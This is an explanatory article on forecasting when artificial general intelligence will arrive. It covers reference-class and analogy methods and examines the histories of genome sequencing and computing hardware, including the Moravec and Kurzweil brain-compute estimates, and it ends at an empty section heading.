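# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence from past technologies: reference classes and analogies

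## How past cases are turned into a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Building such programs has been one of the central aims of AI research since the field began, which most accounts date to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something like it will arrive, given as a single year or as a spread of probabilities over many years. Some timelines are based on studying AI systems themselves. Others are based on history, such as how long it took to get from the first gliders to the airliner, or from discovering the structure of DNA to sequencing the human genome.

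The two main ways to forecast from history are base rates and analogies. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across a set of past cases, while an analogy applies a lesson from one case to another. Both methods are much older than AI, and the clearest rules for using base rates come from psychologists and railway planners.

### What the forecasts are about

*Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (Davidson, 2021), produced for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses the definition of AGI above. Other forecasters predict different milestones, and the choice of milestone can change the forecast date by decades.

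*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One group was asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was asked about "full automation of labour", which exists once engineers could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although the two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

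Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. It may have arisen because the labour question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, or because only the machine-intelligence question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Smaller changes in wording also had large effects. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked to name a probability for a given year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years.

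Both of these milestones include physical work, such as wiring a house, which Davidson's definition of AGI does not require. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition closer to Davidson's. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050.

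*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The 23-year gap between this and the 2050 forecast reflects both a real disagreement about the world and a difference in what the two groups are predicting.

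### The inside and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster might have. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, knowledge of the author, style and plot is information about the case, while knowledge of how novels sell in general is information about the distribution. A forecast based on the details of the case is now called the inside view, and one based on how similar cases turned out is called the outside view.

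People rely heavily on the inside view even when they know little about the case, which makes them optimistic when they plan. Kahneman and Tversky explained that planners ignore each possible problem because it is unlikely, and don't intuitively combine the risks. A building, for example, is finished on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 65%.

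*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman made this mistake himself. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members privately guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

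It would be easy to conclude that the inside view is worthless. Kahneman and Tversky concluded something milder: start from the particulars, then pull the estimate back towards the average of the class. Their formula is

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where ρ is the correlation between predictions of this kind and what later happened. In their example an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The expert can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better about 80% of the time, which converts to a ρ of roughly 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. With no predictive skill at all (ρ = 0) the forecaster should simply give the class average, and with perfect skill (ρ = 1) the intuition stands.

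They themselves raised an objection that matters a good deal for AGI, which is that a forecaster who follows the formula will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch the few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. That makes the formula a sound policy for a publisher with hundreds of books, but it is less reassuring to someone with a single question who is asking because the outcome might be exceptional.

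### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the outside view into a routine procedure. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and the method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, for instance how far each project overran its budget.
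3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi assembled such classes of transport projects for the British government. Half of the finished rail projects had cost overruns of no more than 40%, and four in five had overruns of no more than 57%. These figures became "uplifts", percentages that planners add to a new budget. Planners add 40% if they accept an even chance of overspending, or 57% if they want an 80% chance of staying within budget.

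The first practical use was Edinburgh's Tram Line 2, in 2004. Its promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added a 25% allowance for contingencies and optimism, which brought the total to about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the figures for the Scottish Parliament and applied the rail uplifts to the base cost:

- even chance of staying within budget: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
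- 80% chance of staying within budget: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The promoters' figure was lower than even the budget with a 50% chance of being exceeded. The calculation so far uses no details specific to the project, such as the route, the contractor or the state of Edinburgh's drains. Those details are considered in the third step, which the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes as asking whether the project is more or less risky than its class. Arup thought Line 2 was riskier because it was at an earlier stage than the point of decision, for which the government intended its uplifts. Planners have since used the method on many larger schemes, including London's Crossrail, whose cost *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives as £16 billion.

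The method works for trams for three reasons. First, many earlier projects have been completed; the class for roads held 172. Second, overruns are measured on a common scale, so a metro and a high-speed line can belong to the same distribution even though their costs differ enormously. Third, the distribution has been stable. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over 70 years of data, so past planners' errors were a good guide to those of present planners.

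AGI has none of these advantages. There are no finished examples, and there is no agreed scale for comparing AGI with the aeroplane and the genome. Flyvbjerg concedes that a class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. Predicting when AGI will arrive looks much like predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, which Kahneman and Tversky listed among the problems with little or no distributional information, where an expert has to rely on the particulars alone.

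They did suggest a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. The percentages by which two projects overran can be compared quite easily, even if the products are unrelated and their development costs may be impossible to compare. Forecasters of AGI do something similar when they ask how many years a field took to reach its stated goal, whatever the goal was. However, this measure groups together goals of very different difficulty.

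In project planning, correcting a forecast against past cases nearly always pushes back the completion date and raises the estimated cost, because people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. A forecast about a whole field of research may not share that bias. Superforecasters are people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. They tend to start from base rates, and over the 18 months to October 2026 they underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

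### Analogies

When people can't find a class of similar cases, they argue by analogy from a single case. An analogy has a source (the case they know), a target (the case they are asking about), some features that the two share, and a further feature of the source that they infer the target also has.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. They compare AI with the electrification of American factories, since both are general-purpose technologies, useful across most of the economy. Productivity gains in manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, so the analogy implies a long wait between the first capable AI systems and any large economic effect. Sarma and colleagues then give three reasons the wait might be shorter: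 software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment. They advise decision-makers not to assume that past delays will recur.

The quality of an analogy depends on whether the features the two technologies share affected the outcome being forecast. Suppose electricity paid off slowly because owners had to redesign their factories around it. The comparison then has some force for AI, to the extent that firms must also redesign their work. If the delay came from building power stations and stringing cables, the comparison has less force, since much of the equipment for delivering software is already in place. Listing more resemblances does not settle which explanation is right.

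A base rate, by contrast, relies on the number of cases and doesn't require a theory of why projects overrun. An unusual feature of the Edinburgh tram would hardly have changed Arup's calculation, because the rail class already included many unusual projects, whereas one relevant difference can invalidate an analogy. A single case can show that something once took 40 years, but it provides no spread from which to estimate the odds that the next thing will take 15 years or 200. Analogies are better for suggesting what to look for, such as a bottleneck or a missing component, than for estimating a probability.

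### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone don't determine which class to use. In Kahneman and Tversky's example of forecasting a novel's sales, the novel could be compared with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels generally. The widest class gives the best statistics but the loosest comparison. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them.

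The choice of reference class can change a forecast greatly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AGI arrives within the next 25 years. One historian has a list of 40 technical goals that well-funded fields set themselves and that most experts thought feasible. The fields reached 16 of those goals within 25 years, or 40%. A second historian has a list of 100 inventions that their backers expected to replace most human work of some broad kind. Three of them did so within 25 years, or 3%. AGI fits both descriptions and both counts are correct, but the first list gives a probability about thirteen times as high as the second.

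A forecaster could keep only the cases that appear on both lists. That might leave four cases with one success, a base rate of 25%, but if one more had succeeded, the rate would be 50%. Averaging the two original figures gives 21.5%, but the choice of equal weights doesn't come from the lists. Davidson uses four reference classes and weights them by judgement.

Philosophers have known about the reference class problem since the nineteenth century, and have usually treated it as a defect of frequentism, the theory that identifies a probability with a frequency in some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it also affects versions of the main rival theories, including some that treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and that the versions that avoid it offer too little to guide anyone's reasoning. Hájek proposes treating every probability as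 conditional. AGI then has one probability given that it is a feasible goal of a funded field and another given that it is a labour-replacing invention, and the two do not contradict each other. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the "true" one, but Hájek grants that it leaves open which one to act on.

An insurer with a million policies can find out which groupings of customers predict claims and drop the ones that do not. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem in this way across many predictions, but cannot solve it for an individual case. That limit would apply to forecasts of AGI, because its arrival is an individual case.

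### The one-generation argument

The most familiar appeal to history in this area is less formal than any of the above. Within one working life biologists went from not knowing the structure of DNA to reading the human genome, and engineers went from room-sized calculators to the smartphone. So perhaps AI researchers, who do not yet know how to build a general intelligence, will manage it within a generation too. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

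1. Several fields went from ignorance to mastery within about 25 to 50 years.
2. AI research resembles those fields in whatever made them fast.
3. AI research has reached a stage comparable to the one at which those fields began their run.

Davidson says that research in science and engineering often achieves "highly ambitious goals within a number of decades", which is close to the first premise. A handful of famous cases cannot support "often", which is a stronger claim than "several".

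The third premise implicitly depends on a choice of starting date. A 50-year generation that began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 ended in 2006 without AGI. Starting instead in 2012, when large neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives a window from 2037 to 2062. Someone who picks the later date needs to justify it from the inside view, by explaining what changed in AI around then and why that change resembles the beginning of modern genetics more than the first half-century of AI did.

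The weaker of the two conclusions people draw from these premises is that nobody can dismiss the arrival of AGI within a lifetime. A few genuine cases are enough to support this, because they refute the claim that no field ever moves so far so quickly. They do so even if someone picked them for their speed, since a counterexample refutes a universal claim however it was found. But the weak conclusion is compatible with almost any probability. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving within 50 years can accept it, as can someone who gives it 90%.

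The strong conclusion is that people should expect AGI within some stated period, say the next 25 to 50 years. This is a claim about frequency, so choosing cases because of how they turned out, which is called selection bias, seriously distorts it. Suppose a book on technology describes six fields that reached mastery within a generation. The base rate is 50% if 12 fields set out with comparable ambitions, but only 2% if 300 did, and the six success stories can't show which is right. In the case of Kahneman's curriculum team, if the expert had recalled only the teams that finished, the answer would have been seven to ten years, with no mention of the 40% that gave up.

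## Genetics: from unknown molecule to sequenced genome

Of the success stories behind the one-generation argument, genetics has the best records. The scientists who sequenced the human genome published running counts of the DNA letters they had completed, and the US government tracked the cost of sequencing for two decades afterwards. These records make it possible to check how fast the field moved, and how much the answer depends on which achievement is treated as the endpoint.

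DNA carries hereditary information in the order of four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about three billion bases. Friedrich Miescher discovered DNA in 1869, but in the 1920s nobody knew what it did, and most biologists expected genes to be proteins. Oswald Avery's group showed in 1944 that DNA could pass a trait from one strain of bacteria to another, and James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its double-helix structure in 1953. Methods for sequencing DNA, or reading the order of its bases, came in the mid-1970s, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health. The project itself, an international public effort, ran from 1990 to 2003. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place,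 which made gene editing far easier.

### Kurzweil's seven doublings

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known forecasting lesson from this history. As Kurzweil (2007) tells it, scientists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1989, and mainstream opinion doubted that anyone could collect the rest in 15 years. Seven and a half years into the project they had 1%, and the sceptics felt vindicated. But the total was doubling about once a year, and 1% is only seven doublings from the end:

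1% × 2⁷ = 128%

A straight line drawn through the same point would have put completion more than 700 years away. Kurzweil claims more generally that people judge an exponential process by its early results, when it looks like a failure, and he applies the same reasoning to brain scanning and computing.

Kurzweil (2006) gives a different version of the story, in which the project had reached 2% after ten years and sceptics had said it would take at least a hundred. The two versions are inconsistent, because the first version's 1% at seven and a half years, doubling annually, would be nearly 6% at ten. The second version also doesn't reach the end on schedule, since five more annual doublings from 2% give only 64% at year 15.

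The project's own figures differ from both and come in two grades. "Draft" sequence had gaps and was about 99.9% accurate, while "finished" sequence had at most one error in 10,000 letters and as few gaps as the technology allowed.

| Date | Finished | Finished or in draft |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1998 | about 6% | no figure |
| November 1999 | no figure | about one third |
| March 2000 | no figure | about two thirds |
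| May 2000 | about 20% | about 85% |
| June 2000 | 24% | about 85% |
| April 2003 | 99% of the gene-containing part | the same |

The 1998 figure is from the sequencing goals of the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The next two are from the Human Genome Project's *Human Genome Sequence 2/3 Complete* (2000), which dates the two-billionth letter to four months after the one-billionth. The rest are from three later announcements: the Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* (2000), NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) and NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

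The 15-year Human Genome Project began in 1990, so its midpoint was in the spring of 1998. If 6% of the genome was finished that autumn, the share in the spring was probably well above 1%. The claim that 2% was finished after ten years is off by much more, because by 2000 scientists had finished about a quarter of the genome and drafted most of the rest.

Correcting the figures strengthens Kurzweil's main point, because exponential extrapolation would have predicted the rest of this project much better than linear extrapolation. The share sequenced rose from roughly 6% to 96% in the four and a half years to April 2003, which is four doublings, or about one every 13 months. A forecaster who knew the true figure in autumn 1998 and assumed annual doubling would have predicted completion in late 2002, about half a year too early. One who extended the average pace of the first eight years would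 have predicted another 125 years.

Sequencing did not progress at a steady exponential rate, though. The finished share of the genome doubled twice in the first 20 months after autumn 1998, then took almost three years to double twice more. The share including draft sequence rose from a third to two thirds in four months.

### Machines, money and a rival

Some of the early slowness was deliberate. The scientists first mapped the chromosomes, so that they would know where each piece of sequence belonged, and then ran pilot projects. NHGRI dates the main production of the draft to the 15 months from April 1999 to June 2000. The low share sequenced by the project's halfway point is therefore weak evidence of how fast the sequencing centres could work once full-scale production began. In his curve, Kurzweil treats mapping, pilots and mass production as one process growing at its natural rate.

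Sequencing still became much faster. In March 2000 the consortium was assembling 12,000 letters a minute. According to the Human Genome Project, the same amount had taken 20 minutes three years earlier and a year or more twenty years earlier. Going from a year to a minute is a speedup of about 500,000 times, or 19 doublings in 20 years, very close to Kurzweil's one a year. But output rose twentyfold in the last three of those years, whereas annual doubling would have raised it eightfold. Eric Lander, who ran one of the largest centres, credited the acceleration to automation, informatics and better organisation.

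Bigger budgets also helped increase sequencing capacity. In 1998 the large centres could finish about 90 million letters a year at around 50 cents each. By November 2002, Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports, capacity was above 1,400 million letters a year at under 9 cents each. Capacity had grown about 15-fold while the cost per letter had fallen between five- and sixfold, so running at full capacity would have cost nearly three times as much per year as in 1998. By this rough estimate, about two and a half of the four doublings in capacity came from cheaper sequencing and one and a half from bigger budgets.

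The effect of competition is harder to estimate. In May 1998 Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a private venture, soon named Celera Genomics, to sequence the genome ahead of the public project. That September the public project brought its deadline forward from 2005 to 2003. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) quotes Francis Collins, the head of NHGRI, as admitting that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect". Collins also insisted that the public centres would have gone ahead without them, but many people in the private sector did not believe him.

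The dates partly support Collins, who published a claim to be ahead of schedule in 1995, three years before Celera was founded. The rush to produce a draft looks more like a response to a rival. The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* reports that the consortium moved the draft's target from December 2001 to spring 2000, under growing pressure from private efforts. Celera and the public consortium announced their drafts together in June 2000. So the sharpest jump in the figures, from a third to 85% in about half a year, owed much to the decision to produce rough sequence first and refine it later.

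The doubling was real, but it depended on what funders and managers chose to do, so a forecaster who relied on it was also implicitly predicting those choices.

### The price of a genome

Data on sequencing costs cover a longer period than progress on one genome, and people often cite the fall in cost as the model of a technology that beat all expectations. The common comparison between the project's $2.7 billion budget and today's price of around $100 exaggerates this fall, because the budget also paid for maps, new technology, ethics research and the genomes of mice and worms. The Department of Energy, which co-funded the project, describes human sequencing as a small fraction of the total. NHGRI estimates that the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that sequencing a second with 2003 methods would have cost about $50 million.

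From 2001 to 2022, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) collected sequencing costs from the centres it funded. Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* gives the first and last figures as $95 million and $525 per genome, and NHGRI's own account gives those in between. The natural benchmark for this decline is Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double every two years.

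| Period | Cost per genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2006 | $95 million to $14 million | about 22 months |
| 2006 to late 2015 | $14 million to under $1,500 | about 9 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | under $1,500 to $525 | over 4 years |

Until 2007 the cost of sequencing a genome fell only as fast as Moore's law. The sharp fall began in January 2008, when NHGRI's centres switched to "next-generation" machines. Frederick Sanger's older method read fragments of 500 to 600 letters. The new machines read much shorter fragments, but enormous numbers of them at once. If the cost had kept falling at the pace of Moore's law, sequencing a genome would still have cost about $65,000 in 2022.

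Better chemistry accounts for only part of the fall in cost. The figures from 2008 onward are for sequencing with an existing reference genome, which lets a computer match each fragment to its place instead of assembling the whole genome from scratch. Later genomes were therefore cheaper partly because they could build on the expensive first one. The series also leaves out the cost of quality control, assembly and interpretation.

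Extrapolating this curve would have produced large errors in both directions. Someone in 2006 who extended the trend of the previous five years would have expected a genome to cost roughly $370,000 by late 2015, about 250 times the actual cost. Someone in late 2015 who extended the trend of the previous nine years would have expected a cost of about $3 in 2022, when the actual cost was nearly 200 times that. Both would have had years of good data that formed a clean line on a logarithmic chart, but they would have lacked the inside-view knowledge of when a new method would arrive and when its gains would diminish.

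Prices have since started falling again. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024), updated in 2026, lists a $200 genome from the market leader Illumina in 2024 and an $80 genome from Ultima Genomics. In February 2026 Element Biosciences introduced a benchtop machine that it says can sequence a whole genome for $100. These are sellers' prices, which NHGRI warns may be higher or lower than the cost, so they don't extend NHGRI's cost series. They also exclude the labour and data analysis a hospital needs.

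### Reading, understanding and treating

Biologists were still far from understanding the human genome when they had most of its sequence. When the draft came out in June 2000, NHGRI reported 38,000 predicted genes with experimental support. That was about twice the actual number, since later analysis cut the count of protein-coding genes to roughly 19,000, according to The Scientist.

Kurzweil (2011), in *The new era of health + medicine*, concedes much of this. He writes that completing the sequence was "just the beginning of another even more daunting process", understanding it. He compares a gene to a line of code in a program, where thousands of lines work together to produce the result and few have an identifiable function on their own. This is a sensible reply to people who were disappointed in genomics, but it weakens the original argument, because the seven doublings completed only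 the sequencing, the part of the job that people could count in letters.

The politicians and scientists who celebrated the draft genome were mostly looking forward to medical advances. At the White House in June 2000, President Bill Clinton predicted that it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Collins expected a complete transformation of therapeutic medicine in perhaps 15 or 20 years, or by about 2020.

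Diagnosis came closest to these hopes. By NHGRI's count, scientists knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 in 2003, and doctors now use sequencing routinely to find the cause of rare inherited disorders. Progress in treatment has been more uneven. Oncologists match some drugs to mutations in a patient's tumour, and a class of cholesterol drugs approved in 2015 came from studying people with unusual variants of a single gene. For most patients with heart disease, diabetes or dementia, however, the transformation that Collins had described had not happened by 2020.

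Kurzweil's medical forecasts from the same period did worse than his account of sequencing. He expected drugs that block the "fat insulin receptor gene", letting people eat freely and stay slim, within five to ten years of 2007. None reached the market in that time. The successful weight-loss drugs of the 2020s imitate gut hormones and work largely by reducing appetite. He also praised torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug, for its results in mid-stage trials. A footnote to the same text records that Pfizer had already stopped developing it because too many patients in the final trial had died.

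Gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or altering genes, shows how slowly medical uses of genetics can develop even when the principle is simple. Doctors at the National Institutes of Health began the first approved trial in 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial in Pennsylvania. Over the following years, several children in European trials developed leukaemia because the inserted genes had switched on cancer-causing ones. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and American regulators approved their first for an inherited disease in 2017.

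Gene editing went faster. British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease in November 2023, eleven years after the laboratory demonstration. But Vernon Ingram had traced the disease to one changed amino acid in one protein by 1957, so scientists knew the cause for 66 years without a safe way to correct it in patients.

The same field therefore gives very different answers to the question of how long mastery takes:

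| From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of DNA, 1869 | Double helix, 1953 | 84 years |
| Double helix, 1953 | Sequencing methods, mid-1970s | just over 20 years |
| Double helix, 1953 | "Finished" genome, 2003 | 50 years |
| Start of the genome project, 1990 | "Finished" genome, 2003 | 13 years |
| Start of mass production, 1999 | Draft genome, 2000 | 15 months |
| First gene therapy trial, 1990 | First US approval for an inherited disease, 2017 | 27 years |
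| Cause of sickle-cell disease, 1957 | CRISPR treatment, 2023 | 66 years |

The one-generation argument usually relies on the 50 years from the double helix to the finished genome. That number is round partly by design, since the project's leaders pointed out when they chose 2003 as their deadline that it would be the fiftieth anniversary of Watson and Crick's discovery. More importantly, the claim that genetics went from ignorance to mastery in that time holds for reading DNA but not for most of medicine.

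### What carries over to AGI

Kurzweil's arithmetic worked because the planners knew the genome's length and could express any amount of progress as a share of its three billion letters. The definitions of AGI describe what a finished system could do but not how much work remains, so nobody can say whether AI research today is 1%, 6% or 60% complete, or how many doublings are left.

The genome project's endpoint depended on how "finished" was defined. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* reports that in 1998 some of the project's advisers worried that, without a tighter definition, its leaders could simply declare the job complete in 2003. NHGRI limited the goal to DNA that scientists could stably copy and sequence with the technology of the time. This excluded about a tenth of the genome, made up of long repetitive stretches such as the centres of chromosomes. A separate consortium produced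 the first gapless sequence in 2022, so the last tenth or so was finished 19 years after the rest.

If the last few tasks required for AGI are as hard to automate as repetitive DNA was to sequence, a system could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's 90% threshold many years before it met Davidson's stricter definition. People would then argue about whether AGI had arrived, much as geneticists could argue about whether the genome was finished in 2003.

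Measured performance on tasks is the best available substitute for a count of sequenced DNA letters. Testers can record what share of a fixed set of professional tasks a system completes, or how long those tasks would take a skilled person. Kurzweil's warning against judging by early scores is useful once such a series of measurements exists. For example, Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

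Benchmark scores are only a partial substitute for the fraction of a genome sequenced, because tasks are not interchangeable. Outside the repetitive regions, one letter of DNA was about as hard to read as another, so scientists who had sequenced the first 6% of the genome knew a lot about how hard the remaining 94% would be. A system's score of 94% on a mathematics benchmark is much weaker evidence of whether it can run a laboratory for a year. Testers also write a harder benchmark when models finish the old one, and it is not obvious how to join the two into a single scale that ends at AGI.

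The larger difference is in how much was known about the method. When the genome project began in 1990, Sanger's way of sequencing DNA had worked for over a decade. It was far too slow and expensive for three billion letters, but researchers already knew it could read most of them without a new scientific idea. If today's AI methods need only more computing power, more data and steady refinement to reach AGI, then AI is where sequencing was in 1990, and one or two decades is a reasonable comparison for the time to completion. If they lack something essential that researchers have yet to identify, AI is closer to genetics in the 1920s. It may also resemble medicine after 2003, which had a powerful new tool but still faced a long series of separate obstacles.

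The choice between these comparisons moves the forecast by decades, far more than any refinement of the doubling rate would. We can't tell from history which comparison is right.

### The opposite lesson: seven years is too few

In 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AI timelines, argued from the pace of past science that AGI will not come soon. Bouchard put the probability of AGI before January 2033 at significantly less than 0.1%, but called this a guess as unrigorous as anyone else's. One reason was that AGI requires progress in fundamental science that attracts little funding or attention. The other was that a science usually takes a long time to get from its "pre-paradigmatic" stage to the point where engineers have mastered a technology built on it, and Bouchard knew of no case where this had taken only seven years. "Pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, describes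 a field whose researchers do not yet share a basic theory or set of methods.

Genetics fits the historical claim well. The first sequencing methods came more than 20 years after the discovery of the double helix, and CRISPR took eleven years to go from test-tube experiments to an approved treatment, even though the underlying science was mature. Outside genetics, the atomic bomb comes closest to a counterexample. It came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, but physicists in 1938 already had quantum mechanics and a working theory of the nucleus.

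However, the history can't support a figure as low as 0.1%. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, if something has happened in none of n comparable cases, the chance that it happens in the next is about 1 in n + 2. The list has 20 sciences, none of which made comparable progress in seven years, so the chance for the next one is about 5%. Getting below 0.1% would take a list of about a thousand sciences, which nobody has. Most of Bouchard's confidence must therefore come from beliefs about AI in particular.

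The most important belief is that AI was still pre-paradigmatic in 2025, because the seven years are counted from then. If the paradigm instead dates from the image-recognition successes of 2012, January 2033 is about 20 years later, roughly the gap between the discovery of the double helix and the first sequencing methods. The historical objection then mostly disappears.

Bouchard had some evidence for the later starting point, including a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The results of 2026 count against that starting point. Besides the jump on FrontierMath, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. The systems behind these results come from the same basic approach,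 which is to train a large neural network on a great deal of data and then improve it by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers at rival companies get steady gains from this approach and build on one another's results, which is much of what Kuhn meant by a field with a paradigm.

They still lack a theory that predicts which abilities a given amount of training will produce. Someone who shares Bouchard's view can say that such a theory is the missing science, or that AI is missing something else, such as the ability to learn a new job from a few weeks' experience as people do. Either could be true. But "pre-paradigmatic" would then mean only that AI lacks something AGI needs, and the seven-year rule gives no independent reason to believe that.

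## Computing: extending hardware trends to machine intelligence

AI has no equivalent of the genome's letter count, so forecasters who start from the history of computing have used the human brain as a benchmark. They estimate how many calculations the brain performs per second, then extend the trend in how much computing $1,000 buys to find the year when it reaches that number. They treat that year as a possible date for AGI, or at least for the hardware AGI needs.

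### From the brain to a date

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's power from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina picks out edges and movement in an image, a job that engineers had already programmed computers to do. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put its output at a million such detections, ten times a second, and reckoned that a program needs about 100 instructions for each one:

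1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections between neurons instead:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶

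Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's. Moravec estimated the computing power an efficient program would need to do the brain's work, while Kurzweil counted every signal between neurons as a calculation. Nobody had a working artificial brain to check either estimate against.

Kurzweil's numbers make a simple worked example. The curve he fitted to past machines implies that $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. The gap to the brain was then

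(2 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (2.5 × 10⁹) = 8 million, or about 23 doublings

If computing power per dollar doubles every year, 23 doublings take 23 years and the date is 2023, the year that Kurzweil gave. Other doubling times, and a brain estimate that is a thousand times too high or too low, give these dates:

| Doubling time | Brain needs 2 × 10¹³ | Brain needs 2 × 10¹⁶ | Brain needs 2 × 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
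| 12 months | 2013 | 2023 | 2033 |
| 18 months | 2019 | 2034 | 2049 |
| 24 months | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power is ten doublings, so it moves the date by 10 years if computing doubles annually and by 20 if it doubles every two years. This modest shift is the method's best feature, because a forecaster who knows very little about the brain can still get a usable date for the hardware. The doubling time matters at least as much, although it seems to be the better-known input. Changing it from 12 months to 24 moves the middle date by 23 years.

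In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 trillion operations per second. On current trends, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. These dates were for hardware, and he expected robots that reason far better than people in about half a century. People have since cited 2010 as his date for humanlike machines. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), for example, has an imaginary Moravec predict "strong AI" for about then. By 1998 he had raised his brain estimate tenfold, which adds only three or four doublings, and expected suitable computers for humanlike robots in the 2020s. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to do what any human can do.

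Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges conversing with it could not tell it from a person. He expected the hardware by 2023 but allowed six more years for the software, since he called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, using scanners and eventually robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by 2030. He also mentioned training large neural networks to read documents, which is the approach AI companies took.

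### The law of accelerating returns

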